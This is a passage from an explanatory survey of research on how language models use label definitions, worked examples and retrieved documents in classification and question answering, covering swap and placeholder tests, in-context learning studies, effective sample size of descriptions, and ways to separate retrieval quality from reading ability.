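*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) tested a much larger model, GPT-4. Its main dataset, e-SNLI, contains pairs of sentences in which the second either follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The study assigned the three definitions to the three label names in all six possible ways and measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and around 0 for random guessing.

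GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct assignment and an average of 0.74 over the five wrong ones. The paper doesn't specify whether the answer key changed along with the definitions, and the result means opposite things in the two cases. GPT-4's test had equal numbers of each label, so it is possible to estimate what two extreme kinds of model would score on average over the five wrong assignments, if each was as capable as GPT-4:

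| | Scored by name key | Scored by definition key |
|---|---|---|
| Model always uses the everyday meaning | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Model always follows the definitions | −0.17 | 0.83 |

The MCC of −0.17 is an average over five label assignments. In three of them, two labels trade places, and a model that follows the definitions still matches the name key on about a third of the items, for an MCC of about 0. In the other two, all three labels move, and the model almost never matches the name key, for an MCC of about −0.41.

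The reported 0.74 is close to 0.83. GPT-4 followed the misassigned definitions in about 9% of its answers if the researchers used the name key, or about 91% if they used the definition key.

The paper's abstract concludes that models often fall back on their internal representations, especially in general tasks such as this one. This interpretation fits the name key. But the paper's discussion of the swap results says that models "generally prioritize the explicit definitions", which fits the definition key.

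Other details favour the name key. In the paper's opening example, Meta's LLaMA-3 picks the label that now carries the definition of "neutral". Mohammadi and colleagues call this a misclassification, which makes sense only if the original label still counts as correct. In another experiment, they made the definitions slightly wrong, for example by defining entailment as a case where the second sentence is *possibly* true. A model that applied this rule would probably call many neutral pairs entailment, but GPT-4 scored 0.83, the same as with correct definitions. GPT-4 seems more likely to have mostly kept to the everyday meaning, but only the answer key used in the experiment could settle this.

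The interpretation of the other datasets also depends on which key was used. On posts about mental health, misassigned definitions cut GPT-4's MCC from 0.35 to 0.17, a much larger relative drop than on e-SNLI. Under the name key, this would mean that definitions have more influence in a specialised field, where the model's stored knowledge of the labels is weaker, whereas under the definition key it would mean that they have less. The average is also harder to interpret on this dataset because, with four labels, 14 of the 23 wrong assignments leave at least one label with its correct definition.

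For the smaller models, the differences may be mostly noise. Mistral-7B's MCC on e-SNLI fell from 0.51 to 0.48 when the definitions were misassigned, but the model scored 0.51, 0.40 and 0.32 in three experiments that all used correct definitions.

Another weakness of e-SNLI as a test is that its definitions largely repeat the label names. Contradiction, for instance, applies "if the hypothesis contradicts the premise". Such a definition can conflict with a name after a swap, but it gives a model almost no new information when the two match. GPT-4 did slightly better without definitions (0.86) than with them (0.80).

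### Better codebooks and unstable answers

In He and colleagues' scheme of 15 labels, the definitions contain information that the names don't. Besides separating announced, completed and ended actions, the codebook settles cases that a reader couldn't guess. For example, sending peacekeeping troops counts as AID, not as MOBILIZE. The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,033 news examples. The average macro-F1 was:

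| What the prompt supplies | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Label names | 0.457 |
| One solved example per label, without full definitions | 0.490 |
| Names and short definitions | 0.574 |
| Codebook passages retrieved for each report | 0.588 |
| Enriched codebook, with rules and examples | 0.633 |

Short definitions raised all four models' scores, by 0.075 to 0.146. The enriched codebook added another 0.031 to 0.082, although the confidence interval for this second gain reached zero for one model. The benefit depends on how fine the distinctions are. When answers were scored only on whether they distinguished cooperation from conflict, the enriched codebook raised the score just from 0.893 to 0.914, because the everyday meaning of the label names is almost enough to make that distinction.

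The models still left much of the codebook's information unused. An older system scored 0.824 by comparing each report with hand-written statements and then using a fixed decision tree to separate announced actions from completed ones. The reports therefore contain enough evidence for far better answers than the models gave.

He and colleagues then ran the reordering, placeholder and swap tests on 312 of the examples. The swap column uses the definition key:

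| Prompt | Accuracy, original codebook | Answers changed by reversing the order | F1, placeholders | F1, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short definitions | 0.612 | 25.5% | 0.566 | 0.105 |
| Enriched codebook | 0.619 | 21.2% | 0.519 | 0.081 |
| Enriched codebook, step-by-step reasoning | 0.642 | 25.6% | 0.625 | 0.152 |
| Retrieved codebook passages | 0.633 | – | 0.522 | 0.191 |
| One solved example per label | 0.454 | 35.4% | 0.152 | 0.064 |

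Reversing the enriched codebook changed about 66 of the 312 answers for an average model, but accuracy only rose from 0.619 to 0.625 because corrected answers and new mistakes nearly cancelled out. A benchmark score would not show this problem, but a political scientist who uses the labels as data would get different records of individual events. In the last row, changing only the order of the list of permitted labels changed more than a third of the answers.

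The models always chose the most probable next word, so randomness in word choice can't explain these changes. Identical prompts can still produce a few different answers because of rounding in the hardware, and He and colleagues don't report how many answers changed when they repeated the same prompt.

With placeholder names and definitions in the prompt, scores were between 0.519 and 0.625, not far below the accuracy with the original names, though accuracy and F1 aren't strictly comparable. With only one example to show what each placeholder meant, the score was 0.152. Even these small models can evidently label events by definition when the names are uninformative.

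The swap scores are much lower, but they are harder to interpret. A random choice among 15 labels would be right about 7% of the time, so a score of 0.081 could reflect either confusion or a strong preference for familiar names. He and colleagues don't report the name key, which would distinguish the two, but they note that models often kept the original label when reasoning step by step. In one of their examples, from the prompt with retrieved passages, the swapped codebook called threats AID, but a model labelled a North Korean threat to shell a Christmas tree THREATEN.

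However, the swapped prompts contained contradictions. The researchers renamed the codebook entries but left the original names in the instructions, some definitions and the sample answers. For example, the instructions for the enriched codebook still said that a protest making a request counts as PROTEST, while the entry defining protests was now called MOBILIZE. A model that followed the instructions would lose points. The researchers therefore caution that they can't use the low scores to separate the effect of the labels' familiar meanings from that of the conflicting guidance. The enriched prompt names labels in its instructions more often than the short one does, which might also be why it led to lower scores on both the swap and the placeholder test.

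Each test also used a single rearrangement for all models and examples, and the paper gives no margins of error for these scores. Human coders did not take the same test, and they would probably make more mistakes too if they had to use a codebook in which threats were labeled AID.

### Larger models and codebooks written for people

Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are a poor guide to the best systems of 2026. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, tested GPT 5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, along with a smaller version and two Qwen models. They took three codebooks that economists had written for human annotators and used them as prompts, almost unchanged. One codebook separates promises from empty talk in chat messages between players of an economic game. The other two rate a player's strategic thinking on a numbered scale, roughly by how many steps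 of other players' reasoning the player takes into account. GPT 5.4 agreed with the human labels as follows (in %):

| Task | One-line description | Full codebook text | Full text and worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 73.2 | 74.2 | 88.2 |
| Strategic thinking, levels 0–3 | 47.4 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| Strategic thinking, levels 0–5 | 49.6 | 81.0 | 81.7 |

The numbered levels work much like placeholders, because "2" has no everyday meaning that helps classify a message. GPT 5.4 gained more than 30 points on both of these tasks when it had the full text, which is good evidence that a large model uses definitions when the label names are uninformative. The full text also explains the game and the theory behind the scale, but on the first strategic task these additions made little difference to GPT 5.4 once the prompt included the detailed category definitions. The definitions therefore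 seem to account for most of the gain on that task.

Reasoning did not reliably make up for the missing text. With the one-line description, reasoning lowered GPT 5.4's accuracy by 11.5 points on the first strategic task and raised it by 19.7 points on the second. Reasoning made no significant difference on either task when the model had the full text.

For promises, where the label name is an ordinary word, the full text added only 1 point. The everyday meaning of "promise" may already match the written definition, or GPT 5.4 may follow the everyday meaning instead of the definition. The study doesn't show which is true, or what GPT 5.4 would do if a definition and a familiar name conflicted, because it has no placeholder or swapped version of this codebook.

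With the full text, presentation had little effect on GPT 5.4's accuracy. Changing the format made a significant difference in 1 of 12 comparisons, and adding irrelevant text had no significant effect. The smaller models were less stable on some prompts. Çelebi and Penczynski describe their material as a best case, because the messages come from tightly controlled experiments and the codebooks are unusually detailed. They also kept only messages that two human annotators had agreed on, which probably removed many of the hardest ones.

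### Where the definitions come from

Comparisons between names and definitions can also be misread when a retrieval system supplies the definitions. In He and colleagues' study, the system retrieved codebook passages rather than news, so its gain over label names alone belongs under task understanding. Listing this condition only as "RAG" in a results table would suggest that the models had lacked facts about the events.

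Adding retrieval can also change the classification procedure. Walshe, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Labelling with Open-source LLMs using Dynamic Label Schema Integration*, sorted bank customers' queries into 77 categories with Mistral-7B. With all the category names and descriptions in one prompt, macro-F1 was 4.0 out of 100. They then showed the model one category at a time and asked whether it fitted, stopping at the first yes. The score rose to 58.4 with the categories in random order, and to 68.3 when a retriever put the most similar categories first. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking a series of yes-or-no questions, and about 10 points came from the retriever's ranking.

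In a separate test with yes-or-no questions, adding descriptions to the label names raised accuracy on this dataset from 81.6% to 88.8%. But Mistral-7B wrote the descriptions after seeing a few labelled training examples, so they may include information about the categories from those examples. The model also replaced some unclear label names, so even the names-only condition included some of its output. Walshe and colleagues acknowledge that using Mistral-7B's descriptions could bias their comparison of that model with Llama-7B.

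When a stronger model writes the definitions, its knowledge enters the prompt too. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write a definition for every label, along with rules for telling similar labels apart. It saw the list of labels and a description of the task, but no texts to classify. For each new text, a retriever then selected 15 likely labels and up to five rules for a much smaller model. On the same banking categories, accuracy was:

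| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, label names only | 68.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 15 retrieved labels with definitions | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 15 retrieved labels with definitions and rules | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, classifying directly | 86.0 |

Qwen3.5-4B gained almost 9 points, and everything new in its prompt came from GPT-5.6 Sol's weights or from the retriever's choice of labels. This counts as help with understanding the task for the small model, but in the system as a whole, much of it is parametric knowledge that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote down in advance. The approach is good engineering because the small model costs far less to run, but the result is little evidence of whether Qwen3.5-4B could follow a codebook written by people.

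Such definitions also can't contain a project's own rules unless the task description includes them. A model that sees only the name PROTEST will probably write down the everyday meaning, which may include hunger strikes. If the smaller model is more accurate with that definition, it probably didn't fully understand the everyday meaning before. Testing whether it can follow a different meaning requires definitions that depart from the everyday one.

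The shorter list of labels could help by itself, as with Mishra and colleagues' manifesto prompt. Retrieval cuts the choice from 77 categories to 15 and keeps the correct one 97% of the time. A prompt with the same 15 names and no definitions would measure this effect. Wu and colleagues did include a control for the rules. On the banking queries, Qwen3.5-4B scored 76.7% with five randomly chosen rules, 77.1% with no rules and 77.5% with the retrieved ones, so rules of either kind made little difference. Retrieved rules helped the weaker Ministral-3-3B more, raising its score from 67.8% to 73.4%.

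A tester can check whose knowledge improves the results by comparing definitions written by the small model, the large model and the people who created the categories. If only the large model's definitions help, they probably contain knowledge that the small model lacks.

### When the codebook is incomplete

Halterman and Keith distinguish two sources of error. In a *scoring error*, the codebook settles the case, but the model or the human annotator applies it incorrectly. In a *conceptualization error*, the codebook leaves the case open, so a model, or even an expert, can follow it exactly and still give an answer that the codebook's creator didn't intend. For example, a definition of PROTEST that doesn't mention violence leaves open whether a riot counts.

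The distinction affects how to interpret all of the tests above. If the codebook doesn't cover a case, a model can do little except use the everyday meaning of the label's name, and doing so isn't a failure to follow instructions. Human annotators would probably ask what to do, but a language model usually returns a plausible label without indicating that the codebook didn't cover the case.

Halterman and Keith used a simulation to show that a better model doesn't solve this problem. In their simulated data, peaceful protests increase an outcome, such as the opposition's share of the vote, and violent events reduce it. A complete codebook excludes violent events, while an incomplete one doesn't mention them, so annotators count them as protests. Each dataset had 10,000 labels from an imperfect model and 1,000 from experts who made no labeling errors. The researchers combined the two sets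 of labels with a statistical method that corrects for the model's mistakes.

With the complete codebook, the estimated effect of peaceful protests was right on average and grew more precise as the model's error rate fell from 20% to zero. With the incomplete codebook, the estimate remained wrong even when the model made no scoring errors. The correction can't help because the experts' labels contain the same mistake. The simulation builds in this outcome by giving violence an opposite effect, so it shows that the bias can occur but doesn't measure its size in real studies.

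The promise codebook may have a gap of this kind. Its full text added almost nothing to GPT 5.4's accuracy, but adding 21 worked examples to that text raised accuracy by 14 points. Perhaps the annotators shared conventions that the examples reveal and the written definition leaves out. The model may also learn better from examples than from rules.

One way to check whether the codebook is complete is to have two experts apply it independently. If they disagree on many texts, the definitions probably need more work, and low scores on those texts are weak evidence about the model. Halterman and Keith point out that this check is demanding because it assumes the experts apply the codebook without mistakes.

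Real codebooks that disagree also allow a more natural test than swapping labels. CAMEO counts riots as a type of protest, while ACLED's definition of protest excludes any event in which the participants are violent. A tester could give a model the same reports of riots twice, once with each project's definition of PROTEST. A model that follows definitions should apply the label under CAMEO's definition and reject it under ACLED's. Both definitions are sensible and the label's name stays the same, so neither prompt looks like a mistake.

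## What examples in the prompt teach, compared with descriptions

The worked examples in Çelebi and Penczynski's test on promises evidently supplied something that the written definition didn't. Examples may help a model recognize a task it learned in training, or they may teach it a new pairing of texts and labels. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) call these *task recognition* and *task learning* in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*.

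Suppose a prompt contains ten film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative". The reviews and the two words are enough to identify the task. A model can then judge a new review as it learned to in pretraining, even if the ten labels are wrong. In pure task recognition, the pairing adds nothing:

p(y | x, pairs) = p(y | x, texts, labels)

Here x is the new text, y is its label, and the right-hand side lists the example texts and their labels separately. If the labels are "@" and "#" instead, only the pairing of texts with labels shows which symbol means "positive", so the model has to learn from that pairing.

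### Random labels and meaningless labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much the pairing of text and label matters by giving each demonstration a random label from the permitted set. They used 26 datasets, usually 16 demonstrations, and six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. (They count 12 models because they ran each one with two methods of computing the answer.) Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most setups. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the kind of text, the permitted labels and the format.

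Random labels are a fairly mild change, though, because with two possible labels, about half the examples are still labeled correctly by chance. When every label was wrong, one model, GPT-J, performed nearly 10% worse on classification tasks, but still better than without demonstrations.

Pan and colleagues added a condition with meaningless labels and compared models of different sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets:

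| Condition | Labels in the demonstrations | What a score above chance indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Familiar names, correctly paired | Recognition, learning or both |
| Random | Familiar names, paired at random | Recognition |
| Abstract | Numbers, correctly paired, with no instructions | Learning |

They assigned the numbers afresh for every prompt, because models tend to associate 0 with "negative".

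Scores with random labels stayed roughly flat as the models and the number of examples grew. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points with eight randomly labeled examples. Scores with abstract labels rose with both model size and the number of examples. Small models mostly did worse with abstract labels than with random ones, but the largest models did much better with abstract labels when they had 32 examples. With just 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct familiar names.

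The gold score minus the random score measures how much correct pairing helps when the label names are familiar. If the difference is small, the model may be unable to learn from the pairs or may not need them. The gold score minus the abstract score is harder to interpret because the abstract prompts also lack instructions. The random scores could be flat because two effects offset each other, with a larger model recognising the task better but also following wrong labels more closely.

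Newer small models do seem to follow wrong labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) repeated the test on seven models with about 1 billion parameters, varying the share of correct labels. This share made a large difference on tasks such as detecting hate speech, contrary to what Min and colleagues had found. When at most a quarter of the labels were correct, adding more examples made the models perform worse. Models evidently don't need to be as large as those in the earlier studies to use the pairs of inputs and labels.

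### A known category and a lookup

A good score with abstract labels may not show that a model learned a new task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, argue that a model can combine two things it already knows how to do. For example, it can judge whether a new review is positive or negative, then copy the label of an example review with the same sentiment. Pan and colleagues had acknowledged that task learning might be an advanced form of recognition in this sense.

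To test the idea, the 2024 study trained small models on an artificial version of the task. Each model had to compute a number from the input with a linear rule and then look up in the prompt which arbitrary symbol went with that number. After training on enough different symbols, a model could handle symbols it had not seen in training. But it failed when the researchers changed the rule from linear to quadratic, even though the right symbols were in the prompt.

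The same researchers asked Llama-3-8B to sort words into ten classes defined by a random linear rule on the words' internal vectors. Its accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when it only had to find an earlier occurrence of the same word and copy the label. The random rule doesn't resemble any category that people use, so this failure is weak evidence about unusual but sensible categories such as ACLED's definition of protest.

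In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found a similar two-step process in three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each. One of their prompts labels sentences about bad experiences "bar" and sentences about pleasant ones "foo". Attention heads in the middle layers store the class of each sentence at the position of the label that follows it. Heads in the upper layers then compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the matching label.

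Gao and Gao measured the effect of each change with the *margin*, the log probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 means the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the other. In one test, replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite class, while keeping the original label, lowered the margin by 2.87. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08.

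The lookup worked only for categories the models already represented internally. For instance, no number of examples taught them to classify words by their third letter. When the researchers inserted the missing class information into the models' internal states, accuracy on such tasks rose from 50% to 71%. This supports the 2024 objection, at least for two-class tasks in small models that answer immediately. A model that reasons in writing could spell out the word first and then use its third letter.

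The number of examples per label also matters. Gao and Gao report that the model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per label, 60–80% with two and 96% with six. He and colleagues' test gave only one example for each placeholder label, which may partly explain its low score of 0.152. A test of whether a model can learn labels from examples should include at least two examples per label.

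### When examples and label names disagree

Researchers can also separate the two abilities by keeping familiar label names but reversing them in every example, so that good reviews are labelled "negative". In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models' answers matched the reversed labels 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another. The paper concludes that the models can't learn the reversed meaning, and it also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But that rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite. The match rates near 50% could mean that the examples had no coherent effect, or that they influenced the answers about as strongly as the names' usual meanings did in the opposite direction.

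Gao and Gao's method can distinguish these explanations. They ran the same prompts with natural names (M_natural) and with the names exchanged (M_exchanged), and always counted the label that fits the examples as correct. The margin then splits into two parts:

pull of the examples = (M_natural + M_exchanged) / 2

pull of the names = (M_natural − M_exchanged) / 2

In all three models, the examples contributed 2.7 to 2.9 and the names 2.2 to 2.7. In Qwen3-4B, the examples contributed 2.86 of the natural margin of 5.4, so the margin with exchanged names must have been about 0.3. The model therefore gave the label that fits the examples only about 1.4 times the probability of the other. This would look like confusion if a tester measured only accuracy, although the examples had a strong effect. A tester who can see the model's probabilities could use the same calculation for swapped label definitions.

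Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate attention heads responsible for task recognition and task learning in models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They define recognition more narrowly, as identifying the set of permitted labels, and learning as choosing the correct label from that set. A head counts towards recognition if much of its output points towards the label words as a group, and towards learning if that part of its output favours the correct label over the others. Few heads belonged to both groups.

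*Induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next, mostly belonged to the recognition group. The strongest 10% ranked on average around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning, about what a random selection would give. These results can't be matched directly with Pan and colleagues' scores, because their definition of recognition includes applying the model's existing knowledge of sentiment. A model with only the narrower kind of recognition could limit its answer to "positive" or "negative" but couldn't choose correctly between them, so it would score at chance.

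### How many examples a description is worth

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, put descriptions and examples on a common scale. A description's *effective sample size* (ESS) is the number of extra demonstrations that would lower the error as much as the description does. Let R_base(t) be the error with t demonstrations and no description, and R_desc(n) the error with n demonstrations and the description. If n* is the smallest t for which R_base(t) = R_desc(n), then

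ESS = n* − n

For example, if a description and 2 demonstrations lead to the same error as 12 demonstrations alone, the description is worth 10.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate this value for a simple regression problem, in which the best possible predictor is known. Each input x consists of d random numbers, and the output is

y = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + noise

The hidden weights w define the task, and the noise has variance 1. Without a description, each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a large variance τ₀². A description supplies a guess for every weight. If the description is about the right task, the true weights are distributed around the guesses with variance 1/c, where c is the description's *precision*.

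With a reliable description and no demonstrations, each weight contributes 1/c to the average squared error, for a total of d/c. With t demonstrations and almost no other knowledge, the error is d/(t − d − 1), provided that t is greater than d + 1. The two errors are equal when

t = c + d + 1

The c is there because each demonstration adds one unit of precision on average. The extra d + 1 is there because random inputs give less information about some combinations of the weights than others. With d = 5 and c = 100, the description's error is 5/100 = 0.05, and matching that error takes 106 demonstrations.

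Now suppose that the description has a 10% chance of being about the wrong task. Without demonstrations, nothing shows whether it applies, so the best predictor multiplies every guess by p = 0.9, the probability that it does. The error becomes

d · [(1 − p²)·τ₀² + p²/c]

With τ₀² = 10, this error is 5 × (0.19 × 10 + 0.81/100), or about 9.5. The error with neither a description nor demonstrations is 50, so the description still removes about 81% of it. But four demonstrations leave only one direction of the five-dimensional task unknown, with an error of at least 10, and a fifth brings the error below 9.5. The description is therefore worth between four and five demonstrations, and interpolating gives an ESS of about 4.7, down from 106.

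Making an unreliable description more specific hardly helps. Raising c from 1 to 100 increases its ESS only from 4.1 to 4.7, while a reliable description's ESS rises from 5.9 to 106. Demonstrations restore much of the lost value because they provide evidence of whether the description applies. After 100 demonstrations, the unreliable description is worth another 83.5 demonstrations.

Once examples have flattened the learning curve, a description can still help as much as many more examples would, but neither improves the score much. After 100 demonstrations, adding the reliable description still helps as much as adding 103 more, but it lowers the error only from about 0.053 to 0.025. This may help explain why the codebook in Mishra and colleagues' study helped only when the prompt contained no demonstrations.

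### Language models with and without reasoning

To test language models, Nguyen and colleagues used an easier problem that doesn't require regression. The prompt lists a few numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60, and the model predicts the next one. A description adds a sentence about where the mean of those numbers probably lies, for example around 510, give or take a stated standard deviation of 10. The description's precision, measured in demonstrations, is then c = 60²/10² = 36. For n numbers with average ȳ and a stated mean m, the best prediction is

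(c·m + n·ȳ) / (c + n)

If four numbers average 550, for instance, the best prediction is (36 × 510 + 4 × 550)/40 = 514. The d + 1 term doesn't arise here because there are no varying inputs, so the ideal ESS is close to 36. The estimates for 200 tasks were:

| Predictor | ESS without reasoning | ESS with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 |
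| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.5 | Undefined |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.7 | Undefined |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Not tested | 28 |

The two values are undefined because no number of demonstrations up to 64 brought the model's error as low as the description did. Qwen3.5 9B's predictions with reasoning were still almost ideal, but gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic mistakes.

The models might have done well just by relying on an accurate guess, without using its stated precision. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues kept the same guesses but gave a standard deviation of 30 (c = 4). The ideal ESS fell to 13.7, and the three models that had reached 35 fell to between 11 and 14, so they did use the stated precision.

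The researchers then made one description in ten irrelevant and told the models so. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol reached an ESS of 4.8, Opus 4.6 5.0 and Haiku 5.5 3.2, compared with an ideal of 5.0. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 reached only about 1. A predictor that always gives the description a 90% chance of being right has an ESS of only 0.3, so the gain came from comparing the description with the numbers.

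### From regression to label definitions

The formula c + d + 1 doesn't apply to a codebook, because nobody can assign a precision or a number of dimensions to a definition of PROTEST. The fall from 106 to 4.7 also depends on using squared error, where a few very bad predictions can dominate the average. If each label is either right or wrong, relying on a definition that is irrelevant one time in ten lowers accuracy by at most 10 points on average.

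Good performance with stated probabilities may not carry over to ordinary wording either. When the prompt said that the mean was "about" some number, "give or take" another, Haiku 5.5 often repeated the first number. Even among replies that included reasoning, 71% did this, and only 43% came close to the ideal prediction. This may be partly because "give or take" doesn't specify a probability distribution, which makes the ideal answer less clear.

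A test with verbal rules gave better results. Nguyen and colleagues invented a company that files messages in folder A or B according to two of six properties, such as whether a message requests a payment. There are 60 possible rules. A specific note in the prompt narrows them to 2, and a broad note to 20. With two solved examples, the specific note had an ideal ESS of 11.4. With reasoning, Haiku 5.5 reached 9.9 and GPT-6 Sol reached 9.5.

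The broad note did not help without examples, because a quarter of the remaining 20 rules send any given message to folder A, the same share as among all 60. With two examples, the note's ideal ESS was 1.4. Similarly, a definition that seems useless in a zero-shot test can still help a model interpret examples, which is another reason to test all four combinations of definitions and demonstrations.

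For any task with a score, a tester can find how many demonstrations it takes to match the definitions. The tester runs prompts that contain only label names with 0, 2, 4, 8 and more demonstrations, and compares each score with that of the definitions alone. Mishra and colleagues' results give a rough upper limit. On the Pakistani reports, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.704 with the codebook and 0.808 with 20 demonstrations, so fewer than 20 would probably match the codebook. But those were the 20 most similar to each report, and it might take more if they were chosen at random.

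The ESS also has to be reported with the actual error, because it depends on how well the model learns from examples. In the filing test, GPT-6 Sol without reasoning had an ESS of 13.5 for the specific note, above the ideal 11.4. But its squared error with the note was 0.130, almost five times the ideal 0.027. The note seemed valuable because the model learned slowly from examples and needed many of them to do as well as it did with the note.

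## What retrieved documents add

Retrieved documents are supposed to supply facts about the case, whereas definitions and solved examples mostly explain the task. Evaluations usually measure the documents' value as the gain over a prompt without them, but this gain combines the effects of the retriever's quality, how well the model reads the documents, and the model's stored knowledge.

### A ladder of document conditions

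Suppose the question is on which day Salaheddine Sidhoum began his hunger strike. A tester can ask it with no documents, with an irrelevant one such as a football report, or with a related but insufficient one, such as an article about his arrest. The prompt can also contain whatever a retriever finds, or a gold document stating that he has refused food since Monday. Different pairs of conditions answer different questions:

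| Difference in score | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant − none | Distraction by extra text, and the effect of instructions about documents |
| Related but insufficient − irrelevant | Partial clues, less the pull of plausible wrong answers |
| Retrieved − none | The net benefit of the whole system |
| Gold − retrieved | What perfect retrieval would add for this model |
| 100% − gold | Failures of reading and reasoning, plus errors in the answer key |

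The related but insufficient documents are the hardest to construct. *SURE-RAG* (2026) starts from multi-hop questions, which need several facts, and changes only the evidence in each item, making it full, partial or irrelevant. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) also uses five passages in every condition, so a drop in score can't come from having more passages to read.

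The fourth difference in the table, gold − retrieved, doesn't depend on the retriever alone. If s is the share of questions for which the retriever finds all the evidence, then

gold − retrieved = s · L(found) + (1 − s) · L(missed)

L(found) is the average loss, compared with gold documents, on questions where the retriever found all the evidence. The model had the same evidence as it did with gold documents, so this loss comes from the other text around it. L(missed) is the average loss on the remaining questions, and most of it comes from the evidence the retriever missed. Testers can measure the two separately if they record, for each question, whether the retriever found all the evidence.

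Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VELD-QA*, ran most of this ladder on 1,452 questions about real PDF files, such as financial reports and manuals. The models saw images of the pages. Accuracy in percent, with half credit for partly correct answers, was:

| Model | Question only | Three retrieved pages | All pages | Gold pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.1 | 37.1 | 28.2 | 39.1 |
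| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 13.2 | 66.4 | 53.2 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 | 51.7 | 46.1 | 70.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 74.9 | 79.1 | 81.7 |

The first three models used the same retriever, yet the gap between their scores with gold pages and with retrieved pages ranges from 2 points for Gemma 3 to 19 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemma 3 loses little from bad retrieval because it misreads most of the gold pages too. A small gap can therefore mean either a good retriever or a poor reader, and the gold score is needed to tell them apart.

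Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.6 points lower in the all-pages condition than with the gold pages alone, and MUSE Glimmer scored 20.7 points lower, even though the all-pages condition includes the gold pages. Distraction from the extra pages probably contributed, but the procedure also changed, because the models worked through long files in batches and then combined their notes.

Even when given the gold pages, the best model answered almost a fifth of the questions incorrectly. Part of the difficulty is reading numbers from a page image. When Sourati and colleagues added human transcriptions of the tables to the same gold pages, accuracy on table questions rose by 13 to 14 points.

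### What the prompt allows the model to use

The first difference in the table can be very large mainly because the prompts give different instructions, rather than because the documents distract the model. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a small Llama model on 37 questions about well-known subjects, many of them asked more than once. The model answered 83.7% correctly with no documents, 77.6% with retrieved ones and none with irrelevant ones. The closed-book prompt told it to use its own knowledge, while the prompts with documents told it to answer only from the supplied text and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". With irrelevant passages, it gave that reply every time. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model named the San Francisco 49ers without documents and declined to answer with them.

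The drop from 83.7% to zero shows that the model follows instructions, but it does not show whether irrelevant text confuses the model. The 6-point loss with retrieved documents has the same problem, because the instruction changed along with the documents.

*MisleadQA* (2026) varied the instruction while keeping the documents the same. When the context did not support an answer, models still gave the correct one 56.8% of the time under an ordinary prompt. Under a prompt that told them to rely on the context, that rate fell to 7.0%, and refusals rose from 12.2% to 77.9%. The stricter prompt also lowered accuracy with gold documents, from 98.7% to 91.3%. Which prompt is appropriate depends on the use. When the documents don't contain the answer, a law firm may want the model to refuse, while a search company may want it to answer from memory. Every condition on the ladder needs the same instruction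 about using memory, so a tester who cares about both uses has to run the ladder twice, once with each instruction.

### Questions the model could already answer

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) is the classic study of when retrieval helps. It introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions made from Wikidata facts, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page's monthly views. Larger models outscored smaller ones mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15% closed-book, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Adding one retrieved paragraph helped most on these subjects, where a model with 2.7 billion parameters and a retriever beat closed-book GPT-3. On popular subjects, retrieval made little difference or lowered GPT-3's score.

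Retrieval raised GPT-3's accuracy by 7 points on average. The model answered 24% of the questions correctly both with and without the retrieved paragraph, 17% only with it, 10% only without it and 49% neither way. Adding the paragraph therefore corrected 26% of closed-book failures (17 of every 66) but turned 29% of closed-book successes (10 of every 34) into errors.

Mallen and colleagues also report how often the paragraph contained a correct answer in each of these four groups. Combining the two sets of figures gives the following approximate percentages:

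| | Paragraph contained the answer (42% of questions) | Paragraph did not (58%) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy | 51 | 22 |
| Accuracy with the paragraph | 84 | 10 |
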